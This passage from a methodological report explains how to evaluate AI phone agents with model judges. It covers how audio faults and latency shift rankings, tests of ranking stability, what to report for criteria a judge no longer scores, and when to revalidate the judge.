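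Baali and Raj found a real reversal of this kind. They ran 13 versions of a billing agent through 306 simulated phone calls each, and counted a call as a success if the caller achieved the goal and the agent made no serious error. A version using the small model Qwen2.5-7B succeeded in 45% of calls, and one using Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 26%. When they ignored the faults they had measured from the audio, the Qwen version's score rose to 58% and the Claude version's to 66%. Most of the Claude version's calls contained a reply that took more than three seconds.

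Claude Haiku 4.5 ran through a remote gateway that added to its delays, so the comparison applies to the phone service as a whole and doesn't show which model is better. Across the 13 versions, 33% of the failed calls failed only because of audio faults, and ignoring those faults raised the score by an average of 24 points. Accurate timestamps would have preserved much of this evidence, because it concerned timing.

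Evaluators can check how much a ranking depends on any one criterion by leaving each out in turn. *FinTrace* (2026), a test of how models use tools in long financial tasks, did this with nine measures and 13 models. Removing any one measure changed the order of at most one of the 78 pairs of models (Kendall's tau of at least 0.974). The ranking is therefore stable, but this doesn't show that it is valid, because a model judge scored six of the nine measures, and an error common to all six would still affect the ranking after any one was removed.

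An average can also hide a serious weakness. *Position* (2026), which argues that evaluation scores are perishable, reranked 22 models by their weakest result instead of their average, and some moved by as many as eight places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fifth to twelfth because of a low score in mathematics. The shop wouldn't want clear explanations to make up for false confirmations, so it should set a minimum truthfulness score that an agent has to reach, whatever its average.

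### What to report, and when to test again

For every criterion that the judge no longer scores, the shop should publish the definition, the reason for the change, who grades it now, the effect on the totals and what would bring it back. An entry might read:

> We don't use the text judge to score "Sounds sorry" because its verdicts matched listeners' on 66% of 200 calls, while passing every call would have matched 70%. Two people now grade 50 recordings a month. Without tone, agent B leads agent A by 4.0 to 3.67. Including tone would put A ahead only if listeners rated A's tone more than one point higher than B's. We will reconsider this if we adopt a judge that can process the recordings.

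For the criteria that remain, the shop should report the judge's false-pass and false-alarm rates and the number of calls. Baali and Raj give each score with a version number and a margin of error, such as 44.8% (95% confidence interval 39.3% to 50.4%, 306 calls). They never change a released version, so scores with the same version number are comparable.

A new judge model is the clearest reason to test again. Dubois and colleagues advise validating the whole set-up when the model changes, because models respond differently to the same rubric. The effect of changing models can vary by criterion. When Baali and Raj had a second model reread their transcripts, it agreed with the original judge on 91% of decisions about wrong information, but on only 68% of decisions about whether the agent had forgotten a correction. Norman and colleagues also warn that providers sometimes update hosted models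 without telling users.

The shop should also repeat the test when it changes the refund policy, the logging or the agent. Li found that the same judge accepted a much larger share of some agents' failures than of others', so results from the old agent may not apply to the new one. A change in logging can make a previously unscorable criterion scorable, or remove evidence the judge relied on.

Evaluators can check the judge often with a fixed set of paired calls, because people have already labelled them. If the judge used to catch 36 of 40 planted faults and now catches 28, something has probably changed. Inspect Scout stores the scanner version and code version with each result, which helps evaluators rule out their own edits as the cause. But the pairs contain only faults that someone thought to plant, so people should also grade a fresh sample of ordinary calls whenever the agent changes.
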